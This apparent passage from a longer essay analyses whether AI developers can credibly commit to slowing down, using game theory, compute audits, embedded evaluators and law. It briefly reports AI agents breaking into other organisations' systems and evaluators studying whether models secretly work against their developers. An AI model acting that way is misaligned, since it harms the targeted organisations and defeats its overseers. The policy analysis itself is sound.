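A techtrenches.dev post asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and they won't see pretraining begin. Anthropic supplies the evidence for both, and it decides when its security is good enough to go ahead. The 14-day wait has the same problem. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge whether research was for safety or for capability, but he named nobody to check that the company kept to the 14 days, and he didn't promise to publish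 a log. He also wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

But Anthropic had disclosed the delay before the essay appeared. On 26 October, it told prospective shareholders in its prospectus that it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company listed this among the risks of buying its shares, since such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can take action against it. For this reason, even techtrenches.dev believes that Anthropic postponed something.

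This reply brings back an outside enforcer, but with a different job from Hobbes's sovereign. Securities law penalises a company for misleading its investors, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. The company reported a delay it had already chosen, and it can still shorten the next one or skip it. It gave investors no schedule, so the statement would have been just as true if the delay had lasted five weeks instead of ten. The law on securities fraud also covers what a listed company tells the market outside its prospectus, which gives the dates in the essay some legal weight. But a company that honestly announces a plan and later changes it usually hasn't committed fraud.

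Investors would also have little incentive to police a slowdown. If Anthropic had lied and trained its model on schedule, its shareholders would own a company further ahead than they had thought. They would probably lose money only if the lie came out and damaged the company's reputation. Rivals that had slowed down in response would have the most reason to object, but securities law is not designed to protect them.

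Anthropic's statement to investors may still be a useful model. It is better evidence than a blog post because the company can be penalized if it is false, and it required no treaty or global inspectorate. Developers could add more to such statements, including the planned and actual start dates of training runs. A company could then be penalized for giving a false date, even if not for changing its plans. Companies that are still private, or that answer to another country's courts, would be under much less pressure to tell the truth.

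### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor what its models were doing. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence rather than build it if doing so meant losing human control over the future, and they asked every leading lab to make the same commitment.

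Taken literally, this is a large renunciation that doesn't depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI would decide what counts as surrendering control, just as it decides when a rival is close enough to AGI for the Charter's clause to apply. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the two men did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI had been more specific about this three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree on a maximum annual rate of progress, backed by an international authority with the power to inspect systems and require audits.

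OpenAI proposed to measure the thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. It also promised to publish its own figures, which would give up some secrecy because competitors could learn from them. But Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, which outsiders can't check.

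The most substantial restraint that Altman and Brockman mentioned was a pause OpenAI had already made. In September, without waiting for its rivals, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI had just seen its own agents break into other organisations' systems, and a company in that position has good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, as Nixon had when he gave up germ weapons. The pause is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer will hold back when it is afraid of its own models, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its models seemed safe and only the race itself were dangerous.

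## When a mutual slowdown between AI developers would hold

A developer that would stop only if its rivals also stopped needs assurance that they will. How much assurance it needs depends on whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A developer that stops because it is afraid of its own models, as OpenAI did in September, needs no assurance from its rivals.

### Which game the developers are in

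The developers' statements suggest a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when a firm would behave that way. In their model, two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the technology further also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

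Suppose a month of development raises a firm's profits by 5% and lowers its rival's by 4%. If both firms race for a month, each firm's profits rise by about 1%. If that month carries less than a 1% chance of disaster, both firms prefer racing to a mutual stop, so there is no bargain to make. Between 1% and 5%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both stopped, but a firm whose rival has stopped still gains more by continuing than it risks. Above 5%, the firms are in a stag hunt. Each would stop if the other did, but would race against a rival that never stops, because the rival would expose it to the risk anyway.

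Which game the developers are in therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe their work to be, and rivals can't observe that belief. One developer might put the monthly risk at 6% and another at 2%, which would make only the first a stag hunter. The calculation includes only the firms' own lost profits, so a developer that also cares about harm to other people becomes a stag hunter at a lower level of risk.

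The evidence that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma comes mainly from what they do. Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from new models, sped up while calling for a slowdown. But a developer in a stag hunt would do the same if it expected others to race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who want their own side to race wrongly see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Its reasons are that racing makes accidents more likely, winning may be worth less than they think, and one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. If this is right, restraint is in each party's interest more often than it seems. But each party needs to know what the other believes, and a good argument gives one party no assurance if the other hasn't accepted it.

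### How likely cheating must be to be caught

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to B, a collapse of the deal is worth 1, and a lead that B gains without anyone noticing is worth *V*. These values are only illustrative. If A catches cheating in time with probability *q*, B gets *q* + (1 − *q*)*V* on average by cheating. B does at least as well by keeping the deal if

*q* ≥ (*V* − 3)/(*V* − 1).

If the lead is worth 5, as in the running example, *q* must again be at least 0.5. If it is worth 20, *q* must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89.

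If B is a stag hunter, it values the lead at less than the 3 it gets from a mutual slowdown, perhaps because it fears the disaster that further racing might bring. B then has no wish to cheat, and A only has to be confident enough that B will hold back. If A values a lead at 2, mutual racing at 1 and being left behind at 0, it should hold back when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

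"In time" means before the lead is too large for A to undo. Suppose an inspector checks every two weeks and has a 30% chance of finding a secret training run at each check. Two checks have a 51% chance of finding it, which is enough to deter B when the lead is worth 5. Deterring B from seeking a lead worth 20 takes a chance above 89%, which requires seven checks, or 14 weeks, so B would cheat if it could secure that lead in ten weeks. The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but an inspector who overlooks something once may well overlook it every time.

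### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a reason to doubt that openness helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

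Suppose A is 0.2 ahead of B, both know this, and each cares only about winning. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win by choosing just under 0.4, and B would take that gamble because losing is worth nothing to it. A therefore cuts its safety level to 0.2, where B couldn't overtake it even with no safety, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If B valued a safe victory by A half as much as its own, A could choose a safety level of 0.4 without B trying to overtake it.

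Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose each developer's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If neither developer knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because a small cut in safety would rarely decide the race. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, the chance rises to about 42%, because developers cut safety sharply when they can see that the race is close.

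This result is about knowing how capable a rival is. In a slowdown, developers mainly need to know whether a rival has slowed, and they need the chance to respond, which they don't have in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model because they choose only once.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can each respond when the other stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop if its rival already had, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium.

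Faster news doesn't always help if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if their unit of time is a year, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster a year, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes three years on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop together on a set date. If it takes one year, each firm would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A moderate improvement in inspection could therefore destroy an agreement, even though a larger improvement would support one.

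That model treats stopping as permanent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let firms slow down and speed up again, which is closer to what Amodei means by pacing. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Disaster threatens only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's lowers them, and *λ* the rate of disaster while the firms race. If each firm can see the other's progress at once, then

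- only racing is an equilibrium if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)
- racing and pacing are both equilibria if *λ* is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*
- pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

With the figures of 5% and 4% a month and safety research moving at half speed, the limits are 0.5% and 2.5% a month. They are half the earlier limits of 1% and 5% because firms that pace give up only half their progress. Between the limits, a firm would prefer to race while its rival paces, but it holds back because the rival would notice and race too.

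A firm may be slow to notice that its rival is racing, since firms use new models internally before they release them. Suppose the firms discount the future by 2% a month. If the risk from racing is 0.6% a month, pacing can hold only if hidden progress is detected within about three months. If the risk is 1%, they can tolerate a delay of about 17 months. Below 0.5%, no inspection is fast enough, because both firms prefer to race. Above 2.5%, pacing can hold whatever the delay, but if there is any delay, joint racing is also an equilibrium. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that developers who fear the technology more can tolerate slower inspection.

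*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage, any catastrophe strikes everyone, and developers race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen if developer A expects developer B to deploy an unsafe system regardless. A then faces the catastrophe whether or not it races, so the size of the catastrophe gives A no reason to hold back. The models differ mainly in whether one developer's restraint can change what the other does, and inspection matters because it makes this possible.

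### Auditing the use of computing power

An inspector of a slowdown needs something to measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring the share of a company's computing power that goes to making its models more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 66% for a company that isn't pacing and 20% for one that is, with the pacing company using another 51% to serve customers.

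1. The company logs every job its chips run, including how long it ran, on which type of chip and who started it. Depending on the job, the log also records the model, code or data involved.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity was idle. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into work that advances capabilities and work that doesn't. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
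3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classed as non-capabilities work, for example 30 of them.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The method lets a rival learn whether the company has slowed without seeing its models or research. The company can also rent out the computing power it no longer uses for research, which makes slowing down less expensive.

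Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. A company might mislabel its research or use computing the log doesn't cover, and staff might do so without their leaders knowing. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is their own estimate, and no one has tried the system during a real slowdown.

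If the 6% refers to a company's total computing, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%. That is nearly a third more than it reported, but far below the 66% it would use if it were racing, so even an imperfect audit makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose again that a full undetected lead is worth 20, that the benefit of cheating is proportional to the extra computing, and that the audit always catches an excess of more than 6 percentage points. B could then gain at most about 2.2 unnoticed, for a total of 5.2 instead of 20. To deter B, the chance of catching these smaller breaches would have to be only about 53%, instead of 89%.

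The hardest step is probably deciding which research counts as capabilities work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a partial way around it. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its computing on safety research and publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. It could still do capabilities research with that computing, but its competitors would get the results free. But the company might keep its best methods out of its safety research to protect them, which would make that research less useful.

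### Embedded evaluators

Auditors who see only what a company sends them may miss what it leaves out. This is why Amodei and Altman promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Fudenberg and Koh argue that such evaluators can help sustain pacing, because rivals can learn how far a company has got without waiting for a release.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Faculty is honest, a rival has to consider that an unwelcome report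 could put much more than one contract at risk.

Evaluators and companies also disagreed about who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek approval over whole reports.

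Within days, Anthropic had gone further. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that the researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Less trusted evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest level need permission to publish.

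Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of examiners. More people may be hard to find. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the nonprofit struggles to hire enough researchers.

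OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' inner workings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

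In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which matters most to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

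Even evaluators who control their own text may hold back. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face over six days instead of the planned two, and received a more complete set of records only on their last visit. They stood by their findings but, according to Reuters, told readers that their judgement in drafting and editing was influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting investigators after future incidents.

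Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

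These evaluators mostly study whether a company's models are dangerous. For a slowdown, they would need to report whether the company has slowed. METR could probably do this at Anthropic, since none of the exclusions reported so far covers the start date of a training run. That would be a useful test of the six-week delay, which outsiders otherwise can't see.

### Antitrust law, a standards body and outsiders

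American antitrust law also complicates a joint slowdown. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to release weaker models or delay releases could look much like the cartels that Green and Porter studied. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Business Today reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said Anthropic, Google and OpenAI didn't need one to work together on safety. Altman likewise said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption.

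Both sides may be right about different activities. Sharing safety tests is much easier to defend than agreeing to limit the pace of development, because customers don't obviously lose anything by it. A developer that is unsure of the law can still slow down alone or admit evaluators, but it may hesitate to discuss with its rivals how much each will hold back. If lawyers rule out that discussion, a mutual slowdown is hard to organise even when each developer would slow down if the others did.

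Companies could use an antitrust waiver to protect their profits or keep smaller competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" shouldn't write the rules, according to the Associated Press. His objection also matters for credibility, because a company that had no part in the agreement has little reason to keep to it.

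Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Hassabis, who proposed a body that would test models before release, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, and it has power over them because the law requires most of them to join. It can fine members or bar them from the business. An AI body without such legal backing could publish a failed test or expel a member, but a developer with the best model might accept either penalty.

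Some developers will stay outside any agreement, at least at first. Musk suggested that leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models, but joint testing would not commit anyone to slow down. Amodei expects agreement with China to be difficult and considers a general slowdown among the hardest agreements to reach.

A slowdown can hold for a while even if a developer that is behind doesn't join it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced firm's progress creates risk, so the leader can slow down while the follower races to catch up. But if the follower won't slow down once it draws level, the leader's early slowdown reduces risk only temporarily. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its racing rival catches up, then races too, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. That may help to explain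 why a leading developer can accept a short delay by itself, but a longer slowdown would still need the follower's cooperation.

AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow China's somewhat, since the American models that Chinese companies imitate would be less advanced and there would be less to steal. This seems plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American advances, but they would close the gap faster the more they can do alone.

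### What inspection can do without a law

Inspectors can tell A sooner that B has cheated and limit how much B gains before anyone notices, but they can't penalize B. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a duty for the company to fix what the testers find. Without a law, B loses only what A and other companies can withhold from it.

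A legal penalty can make up for weaker inspection. If a court also imposes a fine worth *F* whenever A catches B, the detection condition becomes

*q* ≥ (*V* − 3)/(*V* − 1 + *F*).

When the lead is worth 20, a fine of 15 reduces the required chance of detection from 89% to 50%. AI Futures Project similarly suggests that, with harsh enough penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might suffice to verify how a company uses its computing. But a fine deters B only if B expects that a court will still be able to collect it.

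A law can also bind companies that never agreed to slow down and require them to admit inspectors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to have embedded evaluators. AI Futures Project would go further and regulate the pace of AI development. One of its options would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for openly advancing capabilities. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted a 14-day wait.

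Such a law would turn a mutual renunciation into ordinary regulation, with a government as outside enforcer. If it applied equally to every developer in the country, developers would not have to trust each other's intentions, but they would have to trust the government to apply the rules fairly. AI Futures Project warns that an official could more easily misuse rules based on judgements of risk than fixed limits on computing. But an American law would not bind a laboratory in China, so a slowdown between developers in different countries would still depend on what each side could detect and how quickly it could respond.
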